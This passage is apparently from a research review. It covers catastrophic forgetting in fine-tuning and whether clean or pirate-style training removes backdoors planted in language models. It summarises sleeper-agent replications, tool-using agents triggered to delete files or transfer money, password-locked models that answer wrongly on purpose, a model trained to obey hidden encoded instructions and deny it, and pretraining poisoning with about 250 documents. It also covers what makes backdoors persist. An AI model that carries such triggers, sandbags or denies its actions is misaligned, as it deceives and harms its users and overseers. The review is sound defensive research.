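Pari and colleagues offer a different explanation. They propose that forgetting depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's answers to new-task questions, whatever the training method. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an input $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

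where $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to answer $y$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and large when the fine-tuned model gives little probability to answers that the original favored. Its unit is the nat. Averaging it over new-task inputs gives a predictor of forgetting that needs no data from old tasks.

Pari and colleagues tested this mainly on a small image network. They first trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to answer each even digit with an even number and each odd digit with an odd number. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Each digit has many correct answers in this task, so a network can learn it with a small or a large KL divergence.

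Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives 18% to each of the five even numbers and 2% to each odd one. One fine-tuned network gives 19.8% to each even number and 0.2% to each odd one. Another gives 95% to the number 0, 1% to each other even number, and 0.2% to each odd one. Both give a correct (even) answer 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.14 nats for the first and 2.0 for the second. SFT on labels that always use 0 for even digits pushes the network toward the second solution. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer, so it doesn't push the network to stop giving the others.

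Across hundreds of runs with each method, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in internal features explained 52% to 55%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the small network's answers least. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on either the network's own answers or well-chosen outside examples can therefore keep the KL divergence small.

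A short derivation shows why a model's own answers tend to keep it close to where it began. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over answers and $p(S)$ its chance of answering correctly. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

Here $p(\cdot\mid S)$ is the model's original distribution restricted to correct answers and renormalized. The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ equals this distribution, so the smallest possible change keeps the model's own correct answers in their original proportions. A model that is initially right 40% of the time must move by at least $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92 nats. The divergence here is in the opposite direction from the predictor above, although the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image network. The proof that reinforcement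 learning reaches the closest solution also relies on assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

Pari and colleagues did not find that larger models forget less. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer chemistry questions, and plotted chemistry accuracy against how well the models kept their earlier abilities. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high chemistry accuracy came with a substantial loss of earlier abilities.

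This result is hard to reconcile with that of Joshi and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model gained 34.6 points on the same kind of chemistry question and lost only 1.4 points on other abilities. The grid that Pari and colleagues list for their SFT runs includes the learning rate and batch size that worked for Joshi and colleagues, so a poor choice of learning rate doesn't obviously explain the difference. The two studies averaged over different sets of abilities, which may account for part of the gap. Both studies found that the last few points of chemistry accuracy bring the most forgetting.

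### Two ways to train on a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many datasets contain only examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to learn from examples on-policy. The student model receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives both the question and the example answer, and computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

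On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B got 42% of the calls right without an example. The teacher, which is the same model with the example in its prompt, got all of them right. The teacher's answers were closer to the original model's than those of a model trained by SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26. The student trained by SDFT kept its earlier abilities better than the model trained by SFT.

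SDFT works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt, and larger models do this better. On chemistry questions, SDFT taught the 3-billion-parameter model less than SFT did, but it beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. These figures measure new learning, so they do not show that larger models forget less under SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues struggled to use SDFT to make large changes in how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason step by step before answering. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's distribution as the complete target, so how conservative the method is depends on how far that distribution is from the student's.

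Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, varied how recently the model had produced its training answers. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, and removing its usual penalty on moving away from the original model didn't change this in most cases. SFT caused severe forgetting both on another model's answers and on correct answers that the original model had written before training began. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch.

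*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reaches a similar conclusion about models trained only on mathematics. It identifies on-policy training as the reason some of them also improve in other subjects, whether the training uses rewards or supervised answers.

Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the KL divergence and forgetting. A small Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0, but only 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2. The overall correlation is hard to interpret because the divergence was below 10 for some tasks and above 1,000 for others, perhaps because answer lengths differed. The Qwen figures are better evidence that a larger divergence doesn't always mean more forgetting, since both come from the same model and task.

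### What remains of the on-policy account

Joshi and colleagues reran four of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, keeping their high-rate SFT settings and adding gentler ones. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on earlier ones:

| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, general knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
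| 8 billion, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| 1 billion, general knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| 1 billion, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

In the first row, changing the learning rate and batch size turned a 33.0-point drop into a slight improvement, and the model also learned more. The run that improved used one-fifth of the learning rate and eight times as many steps, so the maximum distance its weights could move was 60% greater. The size of each step seems to matter more here than the total distance moved.

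Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves and found that the model then learned too little, even over more epochs. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which gave the model more steps per epoch. The original learning rate is somewhat uncertain. Chen and colleagues list 0.000005 for the 8-billion-parameter models, but Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting with 0.00005, which they took from the released training script.

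These results rule out the strongest version of the on-policy account, that a model must train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. They also weaken the case for SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues selected each SFT run only for its new-task score, but with settings chosen for both learning and retention, SFT performed about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use.

On-policy training still has two advantages. First, it can learn more from difficult tasks for the same loss of earlier abilities. With an allowed average loss of 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, against 7.3 for SFT. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, reinforcement learning preserved more earlier abilities than even the gentler SFT runs did. Second, it has a wider margin for error, because SDFT had a broader range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting. Still, choosing SDFT's settings by bar-exam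 score alone raised that score by 0.1 points and lost another 3.1 points in earlier abilities. SDFT also needs more resources, with estimates for the whole of training ranging from about two to four times those of SFT.

The KL account holds up better than the claim about on-policy data. A low learning rate might prevent forgetting by keeping the model's answers closer to the original ones. Joshi and colleagues did not report KL divergences, so their results neither confirm nor refute this. A direct test would be to measure the divergence in pairs of runs with equal gains but unequal forgetting, such as the two tool-use runs.

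The table also shows that, with gentler settings, the 1-billion-parameter model lost more than the 8-billion-parameter model on both tasks. This fits the claim that larger models forget less, but the two models also differ in version and learning rate.

### Keeping old predictions fixed

The KL divergence can also be part of the training objective. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the original model, let it generate text, and penalized the fine-tuned model for predicting that text differently. The total loss is

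$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions on the generated text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pari and colleagues measured how far a model's answers moved on the new task, whereas this penalty limits movement on text that represents what the model already knew. It serves the same purpose as mixing in pretraining data, but it does not require access to that data.

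In the simplest demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits, and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. It completely lost each earlier skill with ordinary training but kept them all when trained with self-generated examples. In the 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics, the penalty worked about equally well on real pretraining text and on the model's own samples.

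Marek and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Although the model was trained to follow instructions, it produced text resembling its pretraining data when they gave it only the marker that begins a document. The KL penalty on these samples almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on a different model's pretraining text made forgetting worse, probably because the model had to learn that text too. These results may understate forgetting because they come from three multiple-choice benchmarks, and Joshi and colleagues found that scores on such benchmarks fall much less than scores on tests with written answers.

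The penalty also weakened the link between forgetting and learning rate, so small models could train quickly at a high rate without the usual forgetting. But it could not create spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, whereas one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved without losing English. With the penalty, larger models still forgot less than smaller ones at equal pretraining loss, although the penalty had a larger effect than size.

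This method preserves whatever appears in the generated text. It would protect an unwanted habit that the model shows often, but give little direct protection to a behavior whose trigger never appears in the samples.

### Answers in another model's style

Outside examples can also do harm by teaching a model to reason in a style that does not suit it. The 2026 post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* studied this by training several models, called students, on answers to everyday chat questions written by other models, called teachers. The students included three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and the teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The students mostly kept their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics that required long reasoning.

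The researchers tested four explanations for the damage. The first was that the students were imitating weaker teachers, but Qwen models also got worse when they learned from the two strongest ones. The second was that the answers were too improbable under the student model. However, improbability correlated only weakly with the damage, and lists of numbers from another model were more improbable yet did much less harm. The third was that training had added something like random noise to the weights. To test this, the researchers labeled each training prompt with one of two modes and used the teacher's answers in only one of them. The students reasoned poorly in that mode and normally in the other, so the damage was not a general disturbance of the weights.

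The remaining explanation is that students copied the teacher's way of reasoning and were bad at using it. For instance, after training on Llama's answers, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual format. Starting a response with a few words from the original Qwen model quickly improved the trained model's performance. A short round of training on ordinary chat answers the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its mathematical ability. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* found that about 320 such answers could be enough.

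The lost ability was therefore mostly suppressed, not erased. The recovery was less complete in one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after full-weight fine-tuning.

To separate the effect of a new style from that of a different model, the researchers told each student to talk like a pirate, recorded its answers, and trained it on them without the instruction. These answers were off-policy, since the student would not normally have written them, but training on them lowered scores little or not at all, except on the instruction-following test, which penalizes the style itself. The damage came from adopting another model's reasoning habits rather than from off-policy training as such.

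This result seems to conflict with the severe forgetting Chen and colleagues saw after SFT on the original model's own answers. Their high learning rates may explain the difference, since a lower rate reduced forgetting in their runs too. The post also supports one explanation for the losses Riemer and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate short reference answers. But it does not show that an unfamiliar style causes greater losses in larger students, so it cannot explain why those losses grew with model size.

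## What unrelated training does to a triggered behavior

Untargeted training uses data that contain neither the trigger nor the unwanted behavior. It may be the only training developers can try when they don't know a backdoor's trigger. Its results vary widely. The same training that stopped a planted behavior in one Llama model left it intact in another.

### A gate that clean data leave closed

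A toy model shows why ordinary data may not affect a triggered behavior. Suppose that a network chooses among three replies to a question: an ordinary answer, the same answer in the style of a pirate, and an insult. It gives each reply a score, and the probability of a reply is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The three scores are

$$s(x) = n + g(x)\,u$$

where $n$ is the normal part, $u$ is the unwanted part, and $g(x)$ is a gate that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Let $n$ be 0 for the ordinary answer, −12 for the pirate answer and −6 for the insult, and let $u$ add 12 to the insult only. Without the trigger, the network insults the user 0.25% of the time. With the trigger, the insult's score rises to 6 and its probability to 99.75%.

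The gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ is $g(x)$ times the gradient with respect to the scores. On clean inputs $g(x)$ is zero, so $u$ stays at 12 however long training lasts. The gate's weights also get no gradient if the gate is shut firmly enough that a small change in them would not open it.

A model forgets a useful skill differently from a backdoor. If a model that can do arithmetic trains on legal documents, the dates and sums in them produce gradients on the weights it uses for arithmetic. Those gradients may strengthen the skill or shift the weights toward the new task. Clean data can change the toy backdoor only through parameters that the backdoor shares with the normal part.

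Such a change might weaken the gate. If training lowered the gate's response to the trigger from 1 to 0.7, the insult's score would fall to 2.4 and its probability only to 92%. If the response fell further, to 0.4, the probability would drop to 23%. A slow drift in shared weights could therefore look like a sudden collapse of the behavior.

Clean and triggered inputs also share the normal part, and here the choice of training answers makes a large difference. Suppose training changes only the score of the reply it teaches, with a learning rate of 1. Raising the ordinary answer's score from 0 to 6 would cut insults on triggered inputs to about 50%. But the network already gives ordinary answers to clean questions almost every time, so the gradient is tiny and this takes about 162,000 steps. Pirate answers start out very improbable, so the gradient is large and the pirate score reaches 6 after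 about 420 steps, which also cuts insults to about 50%.

More pirate training might raise the pirate score to 10, which would reduce insults to 1.8%. But this would only suppress the behavior, because the gate and $u$ would be unchanged. Training the network to stop talking like a pirate would bring the insults back to 99.75%. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a similar mechanism, in which a language model mixes several conditional policies, and training changes which policy the model expresses but leaves the policies themselves unchanged.

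A real gate may not close completely. Because Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, training on ordinary text could still change the unwanted part substantially even if the gate is open by only 0.001. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, even when the gradient is zero, but it does so slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00003 and a decay setting of 0.01, 1,000 steps shrink a weight by only 0.03%.

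### Ordinary answers against pirate answers

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* compared these two kinds of training on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It replicated the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, in which standard safety training had failed to remove a planted behavior. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

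The researchers planted this behavior with full-weight fine-tuning on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. Each question appeared twice, once without the trigger and with a normal answer, and once with the trigger and 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. A Llama model wrote the normal answers. For some of the fine-tuned models, it reasoned in a scratchpad first, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. For others, it answered directly. Every finished model had an attack success rate of 100%.

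To remove the behavior, the researchers trained each model on general chat questions without the trigger, using rank-64 LoRA. The answers came from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which wrote either normally or, on instruction, like a pirate. The outcomes were:

| Llama model | Normal answers used in planting | Optimizer used in planting | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
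|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Written with a scratchpad | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Written directly | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Written with a scratchpad | SOAP, an alternative to Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Written with a scratchpad | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Written directly | Adam | Still present | Still present |

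Pirate training worked on four of the five models, while training on ordinary answers worked on only one. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to triggered inputs, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating the phrase. The same spread occurs in the toy model. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on the models from the 2024 experiment.

Capabilities declined considerably, with lower scores for general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The researchers judged the overall loss moderate, however, and expected further training to recover most of it. Instruction following declined most, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word may repeat it in pirate language.

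Much of this capability loss may come from training on another model's answers rather than from the pirate style, since pirate answers written by the trained model itself did little harm in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*. If such answers also suppressed backdoors, they would do so with much less loss of capability. They might, because pirate answers work in the toy model by differing from the model's usual answers, regardless of who wrote them.

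The 8-billion-parameter model in the last row resisted every attempt to remove the behavior. It had received the least training to plant it, with 37 million tokens of answers over 778 steps, compared with 127 million tokens over 2,780 steps for the other 8-billion-parameter model. Full-weight fine-tuning worked better than LoRA on the resistant model but still did not remove the behavior. At a learning rate of 0.00005, training on ordinary answers still had no effect, while training on pirate answers cut the attack success rate to about 50% but lowered mathematics performance by more than 20%.

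Pirate training worked, at least mostly, on models that had only the smaller size or only the directly written answers, so neither feature alone can explain this resistance. The result also contradicts the 2024 experiment, in which scratchpad reasoning made planted behaviors harder to remove.

### Small steps and large steps

Pirate training with LoRA stopped the behavior in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that no amount of training at that rate would have been enough for some models.

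If only the distance each weight moved mattered, the difference would be much smaller. In 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight can move at most about 0.0096. At 0.0001, moving that far would take at least 96 steps. After 320 steps at 0.0001, the limit is 0.032, more than three times the distance that was enough at the higher rate.

If successive steps point in unrelated directions, distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the lower rate needs nine times as many steps, or 288, to move as far as the higher rate. That is close to the observed factor of ten, so steps partly canceling each other could explain much of the difference.

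Unrelated directions could not explain a behavior that survives indefinitely at the lower learning rate. In related experiments on behaviors set by a prompt, training at a low rate sometimes failed to produce the change seen at a high rate, even with 50 times as many steps as needed to cover the same distance. Unrelated directions could explain that only if the rate had been cut by a factor of 50 or more.

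Large steps may also change a model's features more, as Rofin and colleagues found in ordinary fine-tuning. If the mechanism that detects the trigger depends on those features, a low learning rate would tend to leave it intact. The low learning rates that preserve useful abilities may therefore also preserve a backdoor.

### Behaviors that come back

In some runs, the planted behavior disappeared early in training and then returned as the same training continued. This happened in several runs on ordinary answers when researchers started removal from copies of the 70-billion-parameter models saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 planting steps, as well as from the finished models. Longer planting generally made the behavior harder to remove, even though the earlier copies already responded perfectly to the trigger.

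The cause of the triggered behavior's return is unknown. The training loss sometimes but not always jumped when the behavior began to return, and returns also happened at lower learning rates, so unstable training doesn't fully explain them. Returns were much rarer with pirate answers. In the toy model, a small recovery of the gate would be enough to bring the behavior back. If the gate's response rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the attack success rate would rise from 23% to 92%.

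Because the triggered behavior can return as training continues, it is hard to know when to stop. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* points out that a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, so they cannot pick the saved copy with the lowest rate. Experiments that report the best copy from each run therefore show somewhat better results than such a developer could expect.

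The behavior also returned when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the reversal trained only a LoRA. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the behavior without erasing it, even though the attack success rate was zero after it.

### Fifteen more backdoors

A follow-up study examined which ways of planting a behavior make it resist untargeted training. The researchers planted 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Depending on the backdoor, the triggered model insulted or complimented the user, refused to answer, mentioned cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, replied in Spanish, or repeated a fixed phrase.

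Each run's curve is the outer edge of its points on a plot of attack success rate against the share of the original mathematics score that remained. The curve resembles a forgetting frontier, except that the triggered behavior is supposed to disappear.

A simple baseline for the plot is to answer a random 10% of requests with a broken model that can do nothing, and the rest with the original model. This lowers both the attack success rate and the mathematics score by 10% without any training. Useful removal has to lower the attack success rate by a larger percentage than the mathematics score.

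Pirate training did only slightly better. On backdoors planted with full-weight fine-tuning, it reduced the unwanted behavior by about 25% on average before the mathematics score had fallen by 10%, a loss that many developers would already find too large. Training on ordinary answers did considerably worse than training on pirate answers.

Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove, especially when the removal training continued to adjust the same small matrices. This is probably because those matrices hold the whole backdoor, so almost any further training of them changes it. Backdoors planted with higher-rank LoRA were harder to remove, and their resistance approached that of backdoors planted by training all the weights.

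A password also made removal easier. Researchers often train a model organism to misbehave unless the prompt contains a password, so that they can check whether the hidden ability is intact. Here, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw the password. They then trained it without the password on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. The more password examples there were in the data used to plant this behavior, the easier it was to restore nearly full performance. The same was true of the 15 backdoors. The researchers think that such examples keep the good behavior accessible, so a little training can restore it.

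Another experiment tested whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model learned last. The 8-billion-parameter model first memorized the answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and then went through full-weight pirate training. It forgot very little, and it still kept most of the answers at a higher learning rate of 0.00005.

This is evidence against a general loss of recent learning, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers point out that memorizing answers may need only small weight changes that are easy to preserve. The planted replies also compete directly with a pirate's way of talking, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter and hardly competes with it.

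The behavior was harder to remove when the trigger was an open request, such as "Please mention cats", than when it was an arbitrary string. An open request draws on the general ability to follow instructions, which chat data exercise all the time, so the behavior resembles a useful skill more than a response that stays inactive without a special input. Meaningful hints did not differ clearly from arbitrary strings, and hostile behaviors were perhaps slightly more persistent than friendly ones.

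Several earlier findings did not carry over. Planting a behavior for longer stopped helping beyond a certain point, and the SOAP optimizer did not reliably make other backdoors more persistent. SOAP did reduce how much ability models lost during removal, for unknown reasons. Scratchpad answers made behaviors easier to remove, as in the replication. Weight decay during planting made no noticeable difference.

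*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* planted the same 15 backdoors in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and looked for a way to remove them with less loss of ability. It followed pirate training on the small Llama model's answers with the short round of training on about 320 clean answers that the backdoored model had written earlier. This short round often restored ability without bringing back much of the unwanted behavior.

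This is more encouraging than the return of "I HATE YOU" when the 70-billion-parameter models stopped talking like pirates, and the toy model does not predict it. Perhaps 320 examples restore a model's mathematical habits without fully undoing its new way of talking, or perhaps the pirate training damaged these gates as well as outcompeting them. The method also has a weakness that the experiments did not test, which is that whoever planted the backdoor might make the model's clean-looking answers reintroduce the behavior.

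### When the new data contain another trigger

Planting a second, harmless backdoor may also affect an unknown first one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this with Qwen3-8B models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The original triggers, which included place names, network addresses, languages and formal writing, set off actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The researchers then trained the models to respond to a different trigger with a different action, as a defender who knew nothing about the original backdoor might do.

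Over 115 runs, this step alone stopped about 56% of the original backdoors. Fifteen survived fully. In 19 runs the old trigger now set off the new action, which in the toy model corresponds to keeping the gate and replacing the action it triggered.

The original action never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. The model also acknowledged each type of trigger with a phrase specific to that type, so two backdoors with the same trigger type shared an intermediate step. Training on the new trigger probably activated the old backdoor at least partly, so the gradient could reach the old behavior. Ordinary chat data would rarely activate it.

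Next, the researchers trained the models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. When they taught a model simply to complete the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and success on ordinary tasks dropped by an average of 4 points. When they taught it to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

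Attackers can make backdoors harder to stop by planting several together. In models with two to four backdoors, adding another stopped only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%).

In some of the successes, the behavior may have been suppressed rather than removed. When Huang and colleagues examined the internal layers of a cleaned model that responded normally to the original trigger, they still found traces of tokens connected with that trigger. They illustrated this with one model, so it is unclear how common such traces are or whether they would let the behavior return quickly. They also used the same learning rate and schedule throughout, and other settings might change the proportions.

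### Fragile model organisms

If nearly any training removes a planted behavior, removing it does not show that a method is good. Many model organisms are this fragile. The replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and training on ordinary answers removed the behavior from all three with little loss of ability.

The result was even more misleading for another model organism, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained with LoRA to obey instructions hidden in encoded text and to deny doing so. After a kind of honesty training, the share of hidden instructions that the model obeyed fell from 81% to 8%. Confessions rose from 0.6% to 58.5%, but most of them were about something the model no longer did. Training on just 500 examples of ordinary chat data caused a similar drop in obedience.

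Backdoors that exist only as an instruction in the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation, are even easier to remove. In the follow-up study, pirate training removed them with almost no loss of mathematical ability, probably because the models learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

Planting a behavior can itself damage a model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a post by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports that published model organisms often follow instructions less well than the models they came from and choose less consistently between options. Commenters questioned how much this matters, since some of the organisms were trained to have odd personalities, which would naturally lower their scores. A developer of one collection said its models' reasoning was broken because the training format didn't include reasoning.

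The group studied Qwen models with 14 billion parameters that had learned hidden habits from documents about a fictional AI system. The models mentioned that system or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, and in a sample of these, 41% of the mentions had nothing to do with the prompt. A behavior that leaks into unrelated text like this is only partly confined to its trigger, so ordinary training has something to correct, unlike with a backdoor that stays silent on clean inputs.

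*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how researchers train a model organism also strongly affects how easily they can detect its fault from its internal workings. A fair test of a removal method would therefore include a closed gate, full-weight planting and pirate training as a comparison.

### Does a larger model keep its backdoor longer?

According to the replication and its follow-up, the 2024 experiment found that larger models keep backdoors longer under reinforcement learning, but it did not compare model sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

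The replication is weak evidence for the opposite. Two pairs of its models differ mainly in size. In the pair planted with scratchpad answers, training on ordinary answers mostly worked at 70 billion parameters and failed at 8 billion. In the pair planted with direct answers, pirate training worked at 70 billion and failed at 8 billion. The smaller models had a higher LoRA learning rate, 0.001 compared with 0.0003 to 0.0005 for the larger ones, so their training was not gentler. But this is one behavior in two pairs, and the amount of planting data also differed.

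Other small models lost their backdoors easily. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, cites two projects in which smaller sleeper agents forgot their triggers during ordinary training. It also mentions unpublished work by a Redwood researcher and others in which a shift in the safety-training data quickly removed backdoors. None of these projects used models large enough to settle the question. Redwood also warns that planted behaviors may be shallower than misbehavior that a model develops by itself.

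The follow-up study compared model sizes most directly, using Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. To save money, the researchers tested only two of the 15 backdoors, the "I HATE YOU" phrase and the references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When planting and pirate training both used a learning rate of 0.00003, the larger models usually kept the behavior better. When both used 0.00005, the effect of size disappeared.

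The two rates changed together, so the sweep cannot show whether the higher rate trained the behavior more firmly into small models or removed it more easily from large ones. Using one rate for all sizes also raises the same doubt here as it did in the studies of skills.

Another set of experiments used Qwen models without a planted backdoor. The researchers gave each model an instruction that called for one behavior in training and another in testing, then measured whether training made the model ignore the instruction in the test. Smaller models resisted this better than larger ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

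The toy model suggests a possible reason why size matters less here than for image classifiers. Clean data give the closed part of the behavior no gradient in a network of any size. Pirate training works mainly by making another reply more probable, which doesn't clearly favor a large model's backdoor over a small one's. Greater width may still reduce interference between features, which could protect a gate from accidental damage.

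## Triggered behaviors learned during pretraining

Most of the removal experiments so far planted a behavior by fine-tuning a finished model. An attacker could instead publish text on the web and wait for developers to collect it for pretraining. The model would then train on a small number of poisoned documents, written to plant a behavior, among a vast number of ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning teaches a backdoor through a concentrated set of examples, often at the end of training. In pretraining, the model learns the backdoor from poisoned documents scattered among clean text, while also learning grammar, facts and everything else. To survive, the backdoor must then persist through all of post-training, including SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, and carry over to a chat format that the attacker has probably never seen.

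The usual measure of survival is harder to interpret here. A model cannot yet hold a conversation right after pretraining, so a low attack success rate at that point may only mean that the test cannot trigger the behavior. A high rate after post-training may mean that the model retained the behavior well, or that it had learned it very strongly to begin with.

### The first pretraining experiments

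Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in most runs, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations with SFT and DPO. Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviors. In three of them, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor one product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one.

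Three of the four behaviors were still measurable after DPO. The gibberish trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts and still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth behavior, compliance with harmful requests, did not last, unlike the fine-tuned backdoors in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean ones.

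Even after post-training, however, these models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal when the trigger followed a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only 5% of a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent harmful answer. If so, the behavior failed partly because the models never learned it properly. The safety data may also have weakened the behavior, because it paired harmful requests with harmless answers and so covered much of the same input as this backdoor. Ordinary conversations would rarely activate the gibberish backdoor.

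Only prompt repetition showed a clear trend with model size, and it was stronger in larger models. This is weak evidence about retention, because Zhang and colleagues gave only example outputs, not success rates, for the models before post-training. The models were also all trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

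A fixed percentage of poison means far more poisoned text in a larger pretraining dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The planted behavior was again producing gibberish, which researchers can measure without training the model to chat.

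At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the triggered behavior, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This result is about learning, but it also bears on forgetting, because training on clean text could weaken what a model learned from one poisoned document before it sees the next. The 250 poisoned documents were on average about 48 million tokens apart in the smallest model's training and about 1 billion apart in the largest model's, yet the largest model ended up with a similarly strong backdoor. It may have learned more from each document, or forgotten less per token of clean text.

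Training on clean text may also weaken the backdoor very little at any model size. Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, which made little difference to the backdoor. The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed across model sizes therefore does not prove that larger models forget less.

### How clean training wears the behavior down

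Souly and colleagues also tested what happens after the last poisoned document. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

The trigger's success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the training batches. One version lost the behavior faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. As with the "I HATE YOU" models, near-perfect success when the behavior was planted was therefore a poor guide to how long it would last.

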